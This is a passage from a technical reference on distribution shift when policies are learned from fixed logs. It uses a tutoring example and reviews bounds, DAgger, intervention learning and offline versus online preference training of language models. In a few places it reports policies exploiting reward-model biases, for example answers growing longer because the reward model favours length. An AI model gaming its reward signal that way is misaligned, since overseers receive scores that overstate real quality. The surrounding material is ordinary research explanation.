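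The tutor that sets the reliability of the signs at 0.9 instead of 0.8 had an average belief error of about 0.09 when it always explained. If it explains first and then advances whenever its own belief exceeds 0.5, the error settles at about 0.10. The average error changes slightly because the new policy produces different histories.

The Hilbert metric bounds the gap between this tutor's two filters in every session, not just on average. With correct transition tables, each prediction step reduces the log-odds gap to at most a third of its previous size. Each sign then adds at most $\log(9/4)$, or 0.81, because the learned filter multiplies or divides the odds by nine and the correct one by four. The gap therefore never exceeds 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.22 for any policy and any sequence of signs, which corresponds to a difference in probability of at most 0.30.

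These guarantees require the overlap and the model error to stay within their limits for every action the policy uses. The overlap coefficient already covers all these actions, but the model error may be large for those that are rare in the log. With the tutor's signs, an error of 0.5 in the transition row of a single action raises $c$ to at least 1.1, and the theorem then rules nothing out.

### An error that was rare in the log

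Suppose the tutor has a third action, "skip", which jumps over a topic and makes up 1 per cent of the logged steps. After a skip, the student has a 30 per cent chance of following at the next step, regardless of their state before. The learned model's estimate of this chance is 80 per cent, and everything else in the model is correct. Such an error can persist even with a large log if the model shares parameters across actions and the common actions dominate the fit.

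The error is barely noticeable on the log, where the transition probabilities are off by an average of 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. After a skip, the filter's belief is off by 0.37 on average, but the filter soon recovers, so its average error over all logged steps is below 0.01.

Now suppose that skipping, like advancing, earns one point if the student follows at that moment. Under the model, skipping is at least as good as any other action in every situation, because it can earn a point immediately and leaves the student as likely to follow as the best explanation would. The learned policy therefore always skips.

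| | Logged sessions | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps with a skip | 1% | 100% |
| Average error in the transition probabilities | 0.005 | 0.50 |
| Average error in the belief | below 0.01 | 0.37 |

Over 20 steps from a starting belief of 0.5, the model predicts 15.7 points, but the tutor earns 6.2. This is consistent with the theorem, which depends on the largest error for any action. An analyst who used the logged average error of 0.005 instead would expect the beliefs to be nearly right.

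An analyst could have found the problem in the log, where a nod follows 38 per cent of skips, while the model predicts one after 68 per cent. Checking predictions separately for each action, especially the actions that the new policy favours, gives an analyst a good chance of noticing this error, which would hardly affect the overall accuracy.

### Averages over the learned policy's own histories

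The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, gives an exact account of the missing 9.5 points. Its usual form concerns fully observed states, but a whole history can serve as the state. Let $\hat V$ be the reward that the learned model predicts for a policy over $T$ steps, and $V$ the reward that the policy really earns. Then

$$\hat V - V = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\Big[\hat r_t - r_t + \sum_o \big(\hat p_t(o) - p_t(o)\big)\,\hat V_{t+1}(o)\Big].$$

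Here $\hat r_t$ and $r_t$ are the expected rewards under the learned and correct beliefs, and $\hat p_t$ and $p_t$ are the predicted and true probabilities of the next sign. $\hat V_{t+1}(o)$ is the reward the model predicts for the remaining steps after sign $o$. The expectation is over the histories the policy produces in the real world.

For the tutor that always skips, wrong beliefs add 0.37 points of error per step. Wrong predictions of the next sign add another 0.13, because the model's predicted probability of a nod is 30 percentage points too high and its value estimate is 0.44 points higher for a nod than for silence. The total is 0.50 points per step, or 9.5 points over the 19 steps after the first skip.

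The lemma also shows why small errors matter more in long sessions. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the predicted probabilities of the next sign are off by a total variation distance of $\eta$ at each of $T$ steps, these errors can change the value by up to $\eta\,T(T-1)/2$. For 20 steps, that is $190\,\eta$. The bound grows quadratically because an early error can affect all the remaining rewards.

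The performance-difference lemma compares two policies in the same world. If $A_b(h,a)$ is the advantage of action $a$ after history $h$ over the behaviour policy's average action, assuming that the behaviour policy resumes afterwards, then

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\pi_b} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[A_b(h_t,a_t)\big].$$

The old policy's advantages are averaged over the new policy's histories. Suppose the logger chose between explaining and advancing by coin toss, and a learner wants to know whether always advancing would earn more. When a fraction $f$ of the students follow, advancing earns $f$ points and explaining earns none. Advancing also reduces later rewards by about 0.21 points, because fewer students follow afterwards. Advancing is therefore about $f - 0.21$ points better than explaining, and half that much better than a coin toss.

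In the log, half the students follow, which suggests a gain of 0.143 points per step. But if the tutor always advances, the share who follow settles at 29 per cent, and the gain is 0.036. Direct calculation confirms the smaller figure, since always advancing earns 0.286 points per step in the long run and tossing a coin earns 0.250. The learner that used the logged histories therefore overestimated the improvement fourfold, even though its advantages were correct.

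### Fitting a model to one distribution and using it on another

The same difficulty arises when no available model is exactly right. Suppose the learner assumes that the student's next state depends only on the tutor's action. In the coin-toss log, 35 per cent of students follow after an advance, so the model predicts 35 per cent whenever the tutor advances. Under a tutor that always advances, 29 per cent follow. A larger log would not change the prediction, because the model already matches the logged average.

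*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) analyses this problem for fully observed systems, without assuming that the true system is among the candidate models. Its guarantee for a model fitted once to a fixed exploration log requires the log to cover the situations and actions of both the good policy the learner is meant to match and the policy it ends up with. An analyst can choose a log with the first policy in mind, perhaps by asking an expert which situations matter, but can't know in advance which situations the second will reach, because that policy depends on the fitted model's errors.

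If the new policy encounters each combination of situation and action at most $C$ times as often as the log does, the average error under that policy is at most $C$ times the average error on the log. $C$ is called a coverage ratio. In the skipping example, the share of skips rises from 1 to 100 per cent, so $C$ is at least 100. The transition error also rises by a factor of 100, from 0.005 to 0.50.

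Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run each new policy, add its data to the exploration data, refit the model and plan again. The model then has to predict well in the situations produced by the policies planned with it. The guarantee no longer depends on the exploration log covering the final policy, though the log still has to cover the good policy. An offline learner can't do this because it requires new interactions.

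### Reward errors outside the compared sessions

Even with a perfect model, the learner could still be misled by a wrong reward. In the earlier example of pace and praise, the labels determined the weight on praise only to within 1.0. A policy that uses three more units of praise could therefore raise its estimated reward by three points without raising its true reward.

Zolnouri and Cayci convert their bound on the reward weights into a bound on value in Corollary G.5. It compares the discounted value of one policy under the estimated reward with its value under the true reward. With probability as high as in Theorem 6.9, the difference is at most

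$$\frac{B_r}{(1-\beta)\sqrt{\zeta}} \times (\text{the bound on the reward weights}),$$

where $\beta$ is the discount. They state this only for the policy that generated the data, which is the one policy the learner hopes to improve on.

The proof does not use this restriction. It bounds the reward error at every step as if the policy's features pointed in the direction the comparisons covered worst. The inequality would therefore hold for the learned policy too, but it is very loose. In the earlier ten-step setting, with unlimited comparisons and a discount of 0.9, the bound is about 8.5, although any two rewards the method allows differ in value by at most 2.

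Even a tight version of the corollary would omit any loss from choosing actions with a faulty model, because it evaluates both rewards on the same sequence of beliefs and actions. If the learner planned with perfect tables and the estimated reward, its loss compared with the best policy would be at most the sum of two reward errors, one along the best policy's histories and one along the learner's. Learned tables would add the simulation lemma's error terms to this bound.

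### When a wrong belief changes an action

The fixed-history comparison leaves out the further divergence that arises when two models lead to different actions. The derivations below of the size of this divergence are original to this reference.

Suppose two programs each run the same tutoring session, one filtering with the true tables and the other with the learned tables. Both use the same rule to turn a belief into action probabilities, and both tutor the same student with the same random numbers. Suppose also that changing the belief by a distance $x$ changes the action probabilities by at most $Lx$, again in total variation distance.

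1. While the two histories agree, both filters have processed the same actions and signs, so the closed-loop bound applies. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the expected distance between the beliefs.
2. Shared random numbers can make the programs choose different actions with a probability equal to the distance between their action probabilities. The chance that the histories first separate at a given step is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$.
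3. If the programs choose the same action, the student responds with the same sign, and the histories continue to agree.

Adding up the chances over the steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{the histories have separated by step } t) \le t\,L\,\varepsilon.$$

With a one-step error of $c = 0.002$ and the tutor's $\alpha$ of 0.84, $\varepsilon = 0.002 / (1 - 0.84) = 0.0125$. $L$ depends on how sharply the program's behavior changes with its belief.

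| Rule for advancing | $L$ | Bound on the chance of separation in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Probability equal to the belief that the student follows | 1 | 0.25 |
| Probability rises from 0 to 1 as the belief rises from 0.4 to 0.9 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Probability rises from 0 to 1 as the belief rises from 0.85 to 0.95 | 10 | none (2.5) |
| Always above a belief of 0.9, never below | infinite | none |

Separation can also reduce reward. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the rewards at step $t$ can differ only if the histories have separated by then, so the expected loss is at most the sum of $t\,L\,\varepsilon$ over steps 0 to 19. With $L = 1$, this is 190 × 0.0125, or about 2.4 of the 20 available points. Both filters start from the same belief and their error grows gradually. Accounting for this lowers the bound on the chance of separation to 0.17 and the bound on the expected loss to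 1.5 points.

The assumed accuracy is hard to reach. A one-step error of 0.002 means that the tutor puts the reliability of the signs at 0.801 instead of 0.8. Reducing the typical error in that estimate to 0.001 would take about 160,000 signs, even if the hidden states were visible. But the actual belief error at that accuracy is only about 0.001, not 0.0125, so the chance of separation with $L = 1$ is about 2 per cent. For the tutor that puts the reliability at 0.9, the belief error is about 0.1. If each decision differs with that probability, about 86 per cent of sessions separate within 20 steps.

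If one program explains where the other advances, and both act identically afterwards, the student's chance of following differs by 0.30 at the next step, then by 0.09 and then by 0.03. The sessions' histories remain different, but after a few steps the students are in much the same condition. The loss bound omits this recovery because it treats every separation as permanent and adds a full point for every remaining step.

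It also doesn't account for how little some of the changed actions matter. A program with a sharp threshold usually has one because the two actions are about equally good at that belief, so choosing the wrong one near the threshold loses little reward. The performance-difference lemma makes this precise. Suppose the program takes the action that would be best if its belief were correct, with action values calculated from the true tables. When $T-t$ steps remain, a belief error of $X_t$ changes the expected reward of any plan by at most $(T-t)X_t$. The program may overrate its chosen action and underrate the best one by up to that much each, so the choice lowers expected reward by at most $2(T-t)X_t$.

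Summing over 20 steps gives 2 × 190 × 0.0125, or about 4.8 points. This is twice the earlier bound for $L = 1$, but it applies to thresholds, for which the separation bound is useless. It also limits the loss relative to the best possible policy. It still assumes correct action values. A learner that calculates these values from its own tables may also misplace its threshold, and a mistake far from the true threshold can then cause a large loss.

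### Policies designed for a wrong starting belief

A wrong starting distribution is much less harmful in the closed loop than wrong tables. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to Incorrect Priors in Partially Observed Stochastic Control*, consider a program that computes the best policy for a false starting distribution $\tilde P$ and then runs it where the true distribution is $P$. If the costs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with the best policy for $P$ is at most

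$$\frac{4\,\mathrm{TV}(\tilde P, P)}{1-\beta}.$$

With a discount of 0.9 and starting distributions 0.05 apart, the loss is at most 2, where the largest possible total is 10. If the tutor designs its policy for a class in which 90 per cent of students follow at the start, but only 50 per cent actually do, the distance is 0.4. The bound is then 16, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible total.

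The proof does not require filter stability. A policy is a fixed rule from recorded histories to actions, so it does not depend on which distribution the student comes from. The tables are also the same, so the probabilities of complete sessions differ by exactly as much as the starting distributions. Wrong tables add a new difference at every step, which produced the factor of $T(T-1)/2$.

For continuous hidden states, the result depends on how one measures closeness between distributions. Kara and Yüksel give an example in which a program estimates a number between 0 and 1. Half the time it receives the exact number, and half the time an unrelated random one. The true distribution is uniform, but the program assumes that the number always lies in the left half of one of $n$ equal cells. As $n$ grows, the assumed distribution gives nearly the right probability to any fixed interval. Yet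 for every $n$, the program treats half of its readings as noise because they fall where the assumed distribution has zero probability. Its mean squared error approaches 2/27, about 19 per cent above the best achievable value of 1/16.

The total variation distance in this example is 0.5 for every $n$, so the example does not contradict the theorem. It matters for learning because a distribution estimated from samples of a continuous quantity often approaches the truth only in the weaker sense. Kara and Yüksel show that convergence in the weaker sense is enough if similar hidden states produce similar distributions of observations and some regularity conditions hold. The two senses coincide when the number of hidden states is finite, as in the tutoring example. Kara and Yüksel assume throughout that the program is given the observation table, which an offline learner normally has to estimate.

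In a later review, which extends the question to wrong transition models, Kara and Yüksel report that a policy designed for the learned model may fail to approach the best performance even if the learned transition probabilities converge in total variation for every fixed state and action. For example, suppose an action is a drug dose between 0 and 1, and the $n$th model is correct except in a very narrow band around the dose $1/n$, where it wrongly predicts a cure. Any fixed dose eventually lies outside the band, so the model becomes correct there, but the policy designed for the $n$th model always prescribes a dose inside the band.

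The review's theorem restores the guarantee by requiring a stronger form of total variation convergence, which must hold even along a sequence of actions that changes with the model. With a finite list of actions, the band can't keep moving, so the problem disappears in the limit. It can still occur with a finite log, however, and the skipping tutor chose its action in the same way as the program in this example.

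### Keeping the closed loop where the model is accurate

One way to obtain a closed-loop guarantee is to show that the learned policy never leaves the situations in which the model is accurate. Kara and Yüksel's review states such a requirement for Q-learning on beliefs grouped into cells. Exploration must visit the relevant cell-action pairs repeatedly, and the learned policy must keep the process within those pairs.

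Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, develop guarantees of this type for a different problem. Their policy reacts to the distribution of a system's state over repeated runs, such as the distribution of a robot's speed, and tries to bring it to a target. A list of numbers $\omega$ describes the current distribution, and $\omega_\star$ describes the target. The analysis uses a Lyapunov function $W$, a measure of the remaining distance that should shrink at every step. With a learned policy, the guarantee is

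$$W(\omega_{k+1}) - W(\omega_k) \le -\sigma\big(\|\omega_k-\omega_\star\|\big) + \Delta.$$

The function $\sigma$ gives the progress the learner can certify with its model, and $\Delta$ collects the errors. For a policy learned from an approximate model, $\Delta$ combines the effect of predicting the wrong next distribution with twice the error in the learned value function. If the program must also estimate its current input, another term accounts for the actions that this estimate changes. This term plays the same role as the separation caused by a wrong belief.

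For example, if the certified progress is half the remaining distance and the errors add up to 0.05, the guarantee ensures progress only while the distance exceeds 0.10. Closer to the target, the errors may cancel the progress. Shen and colleagues can prove full convergence only if the errors vanish or shrink quickly enough near the target.

The main assumptions are that the error limits hold everywhere in an operating region and that the closed loop never leaves it. In the skipping example, the limit would have to cover skips, which requires accuracy that the log did not provide. When the inputs are estimated, the guarantee also requires the estimation error to stay below a limit at all times. Theorem 4.1 would not be enough for that because it bounds only the average belief error, but the limit of 0.30 from the Hilbert metric is the kind the guarantee needs.

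Shen and colleagues calculate their error terms for a simple linear system. They also test the approach on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Giving the policy information about the speed distribution and rewarding it for matching the target improved control of that distribution, but they do not establish the certificates for the robot's learned policies. Their guarantees apply only to a policy that stays fixed after training, so a program that continues to learn from its own sessions would need further analysis.

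## Training on the fixed log compared with training on fresh data

An experimenter can measure how much drift harms performance by training one learner on the log's histories and another on histories it generates itself, keeping everything else the same. In practice, fresh histories often come with new labels, more data or a different training method, any of which could explain a difference in performance. The oldest of these experiments come from imitation learning, in which the learner receives no reward and copies an expert's recorded actions.

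### Copying an expert

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a policy that accurately copies an expert can still perform badly. Suppose the policy chooses a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert encountered. One mistake can take it into a situation the expert never entered, where it may keep making mistakes. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the policy's total cost over $T$ steps can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\varepsilon$. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, that is an extra cost of up to 4, when the maximum possible total is 20.

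Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects expert advice in the situations that the copy reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best policy found exceeds the expert's total loss by at most about $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant. The term $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error rate that any available policy achieves on the collected situations, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to $T$. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

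In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned to steer from screen images by imitating a person. When trained only on laps the person drove, it kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were all similar and included few examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, the controller stopped falling off after 15 rounds. Ross and colleagues used the same kind of controller for both methods and compared them at equal amounts of data, so the difference must come from the situations in which the person gave steering advice.

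In Super Mario Bros., the program trained only on the expert's log often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the log contained no examples of getting free. DAgger helped much less in a handwriting task, where the program read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue. Training with correct previous letters gave 83.6 per cent accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5 per cent. The program's guesses affected only a small part of its later input, so they could cause little drift.

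### Errors that grow exponentially

Errors can grow much faster than $T^2$ when a machine has to make continuous adjustments. Suppose a machine's deviation from its path grows by 20 per cent each step without correction, but halves each step with the expert's corrections. An expert who starts on the path never leaves it, so every deviation and correction in the log is zero. A learner that never corrects anything fits this log perfectly. But if its actions contain a small constant error, the deviation after 20 steps is 187 times that error. With the expert's corrections, it would stay below twice the error.

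It had already been proved that no learning algorithm can prevent such growth in the worst case if the system is unstable without corrections and the data come only from undisturbed expert demonstrations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, therefore change the data by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the machine carries them out. They do this during some demonstrations and record the action the expert intended. In the example, if the noise pushed the machine 0.1 off its path, the log would contain a correction of −0.07.

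If the expert's control is stable and the system is smooth, the squared error in use is then at most proportional to the error on the data times the number of steps. The data should also include undisturbed demonstrations, because a policy that learns only from disturbed ones can be slightly wrong about the normal path.

On the simulated running robot HalfCheetah, this method matched DAgger even though it collected all its data before training and never ran the learned policy. On a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse than this method, partly because its poor early policies led to unhelpful situations. The ordinary log therefore lacked examples of recovery near the expert's path, and running the learned policy is only one way to get them. This method can't be applied to an existing log, however, because the disturbances have to be added during data collection.

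Zhang and colleagues also study action chunking, a remedy that works with an existing log. The policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out without checking the results in between. This helps if the system is stable without control. Suppose a deviation would halve at every step if left alone, but the learned policy wrongly pushes outwards by 0.7 times the deviation. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation grows by 20 per cent each time. If it instead plans five pushes at once, based on a prediction that the deviation will halve at each step, the pushes also halve at each step and the system's stability overcomes them. After five steps, the deviation has fallen to a quarter of its original size.

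In a simulated task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, carrying out slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting more actions without carrying them out in one go helped much less. On HalfCheetah, which is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

### Corrections from a human supervisor

An expert can watch the policy and take over when it is about to fail, instead of labelling every situation. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) tested this approach in a driving simulator. The program predicts what will happen over the next second if it repeats its proposed action, and shows the forecast to a human expert, who takes over for ten steps if they foresee a crash.

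The program copies these corrections and also turns each one into preference labels. It assumes that the supervisor would prefer the same correction to the program's own action in the next four predicted situations. It can therefore learn about dangerous situations without entering them. The labels are less reliable for situations further ahead, since a turn that avoids a crash now may be wrong half a second later. Success rates rose as the program extended the labels from two steps ahead to four, and eventually fell as it extended them further.

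The table shows success rates in road scenes not used in training. Each interactive method trained for 10,000 steps, including those under human control. The human expert succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a log of demonstrations | 20,000 | 0% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 6,900 | 1% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
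| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive preference learning | 2,900 | 76% |

Plain copying failed despite using about seven times as much human data as the best method. Expert Intervention Learning did hardly any better, even though it trained on fresh situations as the best method did, so the training method must explain much of the difference. When Cai and colleagues replaced the supervisor with a neural network, their full method succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a version that copied corrections without using the preference labels. Both versions learned from interventions, so fresh data alone can't explain the 39-point difference.

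All these tests took place in simulation, and the method assumes that the supervisor always knows the right correction. But it doesn't need a perfect forecast. A simple physics model that treated all other traffic as stationary gave a success rate of 78 per cent.

### Preference training on old and new answers

When a language model gives a single answer to a prompt, its policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive. Drift then affects only the answers, which become less and less like those in the log. A common training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For a preferred answer $a^+$ and a rejected answer $a^-$, it adjusts the policy $\pi$ to minimise

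$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\gamma\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_0(a^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_0(a^-)}\Big]\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\gamma$ controls how closely the policy stays to it.

This loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Training can therefore reduce the loss while halving the preferred answer's probability, as long as it cuts the rejected answer's probability to a tenth. The probability taken from both goes to other answers, for which the log may have no labels. An online learner would begin to produce those answers and receive labels for them.

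*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and online training using a similar loss and the same original comparisons. A large model labelled those comparisons in place of human raters. The offline learner trained on them directly. The online learner trained on pairs of its own answers, labelled by a smaller preference model that had been trained on the original comparisons.

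The study compared policies at equal relative entropy from the starting model, so that neither method gained an advantage merely by changing the model more. The online learner reached a higher peak on all four tasks, with larger gaps in summarisation and helpfulness than in general chat and harmlessness. The study tried more settings for the offline learner, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain its lower peaks.

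The online learner might have performed better because it saw more varied answers or because the preference model supplied better labels. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the answers and labels from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline learner on them. Keeping the data in its original order would have reproduced the online run. Slight shuffling did no harm, but random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training on most tasks. This suggests that a learner benefits most from answers close to those it currently produces. Data from a finished and much better policy also helped little, whereas answers close to the starting model's worked well.

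Testing the policies on logged comparisons would have favoured the offline ones, which learned to pick the preferred logged answer 60 to 70 per cent of the time, while the online policies did no better than chance. However, the online policies wrote better answers.

### How often to refresh the answers

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that wrote the training answers. They applied DPO to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model throughout. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the answers, so they matched the policy when training began. The maths scores are percentages of correct answers on the Math500 test. The instruction scores are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests, with GPT-4o as the judge.

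| Answer-writing model updated | Maths | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 39.4 |
| Every 100 training steps | 58.9 | unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 |
| Every 5 steps | not tested | 58.5 |
| Every step (online) | 58.7 | 62.8 |

The maths results for the three refreshed schedules are hard to tell apart because the standard errors are 1 to 2 points. Refreshing every 100 steps was enough to close the 5-point gap between offline and online training. GRPO, an online method that compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt, did about as well as online DPO, so the advantage of online training isn't specific to one loss.

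The maths comparison isolates the effect of stale answers better than the instruction comparison. In maths, a program checked each answer against a known solution, and this check stays accurate however much the policy changes. For instructions, a fixed reward model ranked the answers, and some of the 23-point gap may arise because the reward model and the judge rate the same kinds of answers highly.

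A theoretical result helps to explain why occasional refreshing can be enough. Each batch of comparisons moves the policy towards the best one, so its next answers are more informative about the remaining errors. For a simple class of policies, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $e$ grows as

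$$C\log(1/e)\ \text{with refreshed answers}, \qquad C/e^2\ \text{in the worst case without them},$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the starting policy covers the best one. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 then takes about twice as many comparisons with refreshing and 100 times as many without it. Each batch must be large enough for the first update to improve coverage.

The theorem assumes that every new label comes from the true preferences, so it doesn't apply when the labels come from a learned preference model, as in the experiment by Tang and colleagues.

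### When offline training does as well or better

Offline learners sometimes did about as well as online ones in those experiments. On the general chat task, the offline learner came close to the online result when it trained on shuffled data from the online run. With a simpler loss that only copies the better of two answers, training on the shuffled data worked about as well as training online. Larger policies also narrowed the gap between shuffled and online data on two of three tasks. Broad coverage can therefore be enough for some losses and tasks, but in these cases it came from data that an earlier online run had collected.

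A learner can also choose which answers to compare instead of using whatever pairs its policy produces. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* describes a way to select pairs before training so that they are informative about all the relevant features. In the paper's simplified setting, two rounds of training are then enough, no matter how poor the starting policy's coverage is.

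Training on fresh answers can even give worse results than training on fixed ones. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, used the same external reward model for offline and online DPO. The offline score rose about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while the online score remained within 0.2 of the baseline and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. The offline learner uses the reward model only once, on answers written before training. The online version adapted another group's method and was limited to 16 answers per prompt to save computation, so its settings may also have contributed to the difference.

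Data quality matters most when the learner copies good examples. In an experiment with an image generator, *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) found that copying preferred images from a log worked much better than copying images the model had freshly generated, mainly because the logged images were of higher quality. With DPO, which learns from the contrast between two images, the model's own images worked better than the logged ones.

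### Conversations that continue from the model's own replies

In a conversation, the policy also affects later prompts. A common shortcut is to treat the earlier turns in a log as fixed context and train the model only on the final reply. Once deployed, however, the model continues from its own earlier replies and the user's reactions to them.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, introduced a method called REFUEL that trains on the model's own conversations:

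1. The current model talks to a user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two alternative replies at that turn and continues each conversation to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
4. Training adjusts the relative probabilities of the two replies to match the difference in scores, then the process repeats with the updated model.

If the current policy is $\pi_t$, the two replies are $y$ and $y'$, and their conversations score $R$ and $R'$, training minimises the average of

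$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\right]-(R-R')\right)^2.$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the size of the update. With $\eta = 0.5$ and scores of 7 and 5, the training target is to multiply the odds of the first reply over the second by $e$, or about 2.7. The difference between a single pair of scores is noisy, but on average it equals the difference in the two replies' expected future rewards.

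Gao and colleagues used REFUEL to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model simulating the user. The trained model outperformed versions trained with single-turn methods, especially in later turns, and beat the 70-billion-parameter model in long conversations. Besides using fresh histories, REFUEL rewards a reply for its effect on later turns, which training on the final reply alone doesn't do, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of fresh histories from the benefit of planning ahead.

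The guarantee still requires coverage. The learned policy can match another policy only if the model's own conversations sometimes reach the situations the other policy would reach and sometimes include the replies it would give.

A simulated user introduces its own errors. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the gap between simulated and real reward in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. Like the simulation lemma's bound, it grows with the square of the number of turns. They prove a similar bound for the difference between the learned policy and the one that produced the log. But that bound would also hold if the learned policy were better, so evidence of harm has to come from experiments.

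Wang and colleagues found that training on the model's own conversations beat training on logged ones on several dialogue tasks. Simulated users guided only by instructions often accepted wrong answers or revealed the solution, which the policy could exploit. They therefore trained the simulator on real users' turns, which improved the final policy further.

Training on fresh histories doesn't always require fresh human labels. *MAIGO* (2026) addresses tasks that a user explains bit by bit, where a model's early replies can mislead it later. The model trains on its own conversations, but the target for each intermediate reply comes from a reference model that isn't shown the earlier replies. For the final answer, the reference model is also given the complete task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) uses a similar method for users who revise a request. A frozen copy of the original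 model is given the final request as a single prompt and evaluates each word of the trained model's answer to the whole conversation. These methods can teach a model to perform as well in conversation as it does with a clear prompt, but they provide no information about tasks that the reference model can't do.

The same mismatch affects programs that operate a graphical interface over many steps. *UI-Copilot* (2026) shows that training each step on a logged history biases the updates away from those that would most improve performance in use. It instead trains on complete runs by the current policy.

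### What fresh data costs

DAgger needs an expert to label every situation that the policy reaches. In the kart experiment, 20 rounds required about 20,000 labels. The policy also has to act before it is fully trained, which is acceptable in a racing game but not in a hospital. Human supervision reduces the danger, but the supervisor of the driving program had to watch throughout and controlled 29 per cent of the steps.

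For language models, much of the burden of collecting fresh data is computation. REFUEL generates two complete conversations for every comparison. Refreshing less often helps because the model can generate many answers in parallel between updates. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 processors for training and at least eight more to generate answers.

Some methods use fresh data that is easier to collect. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) collects conversations between rounds of deployment and scores alternative replies to them without continuing each conversation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps its preference labels fixed and uses unlabelled answers from the current model only to set the size of each update. This can keep the model from changing too much at once, but the new answers provide no information about what people prefer.

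### Errors that fresh data leaves in place

If a fixed reward model labels the new answers, its mistakes remain. Suppose raters don't care about praise, but the tutor's reward model gives each unit of praise 0.3 points. If one of two otherwise equal fresh sessions has three more units of praise, the reward model's labels would favour it 71 per cent of the time instead of 50. More sessions with such labels would only strengthen the misleading evidence that praise is good.

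Tang and colleagues observed that their preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original comparisons. With enough training, the quality of both online and offline policies fell. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online training on general requests raised the instruction score but reduced maths accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. The answers also grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores. Correcting such errors requires new human judgements, or another reliable check, of the policy's current answers.

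Fresh data is also limited to what the learner produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts will all fail 99.8 per cent of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip maths problems when all the sampled answers were wrong, because they had no correct answer to use as the preferred one. A log with even one expert solution would be more useful for such a problem.

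Fresh histories also don't reveal the hidden state. In the Mario experiment, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only features of the screen image and its own recent actions. Similarly, a teacher who can see a student's confusion could label every situation the tutor reaches, but the tutor would still have to act on nods and silences. Even a simulator trained on real conversations models how people responded to the earlier policy, and they may respond differently to the new one.

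## When users change in response to the policy

So far, the student's transition and observation tables have stayed fixed, and a new policy has changed only which situations arise. But students may also change how they respond. If the tutor keeps explaining until it gets a nod, confused students who want the explanation to end may learn to nod. The observation table then changes after deployment, so even a perfect model of the log becomes wrong.

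Suppose confused students nod 20 per cent of the time in the log, but 60 per cent of the time once they know what a nod achieves. Students who follow the explanation nod 80 per cent of the time in both cases. The table shows the results after one explanation, starting from a belief of 0.5.

| Sign | Frequency in the log | Frequency after deployment | Belief using the log's tables | Correct belief after deployment |
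|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nod | 59% | 73% | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Silence | 41% | 27% | 0.32 | 0.48 |

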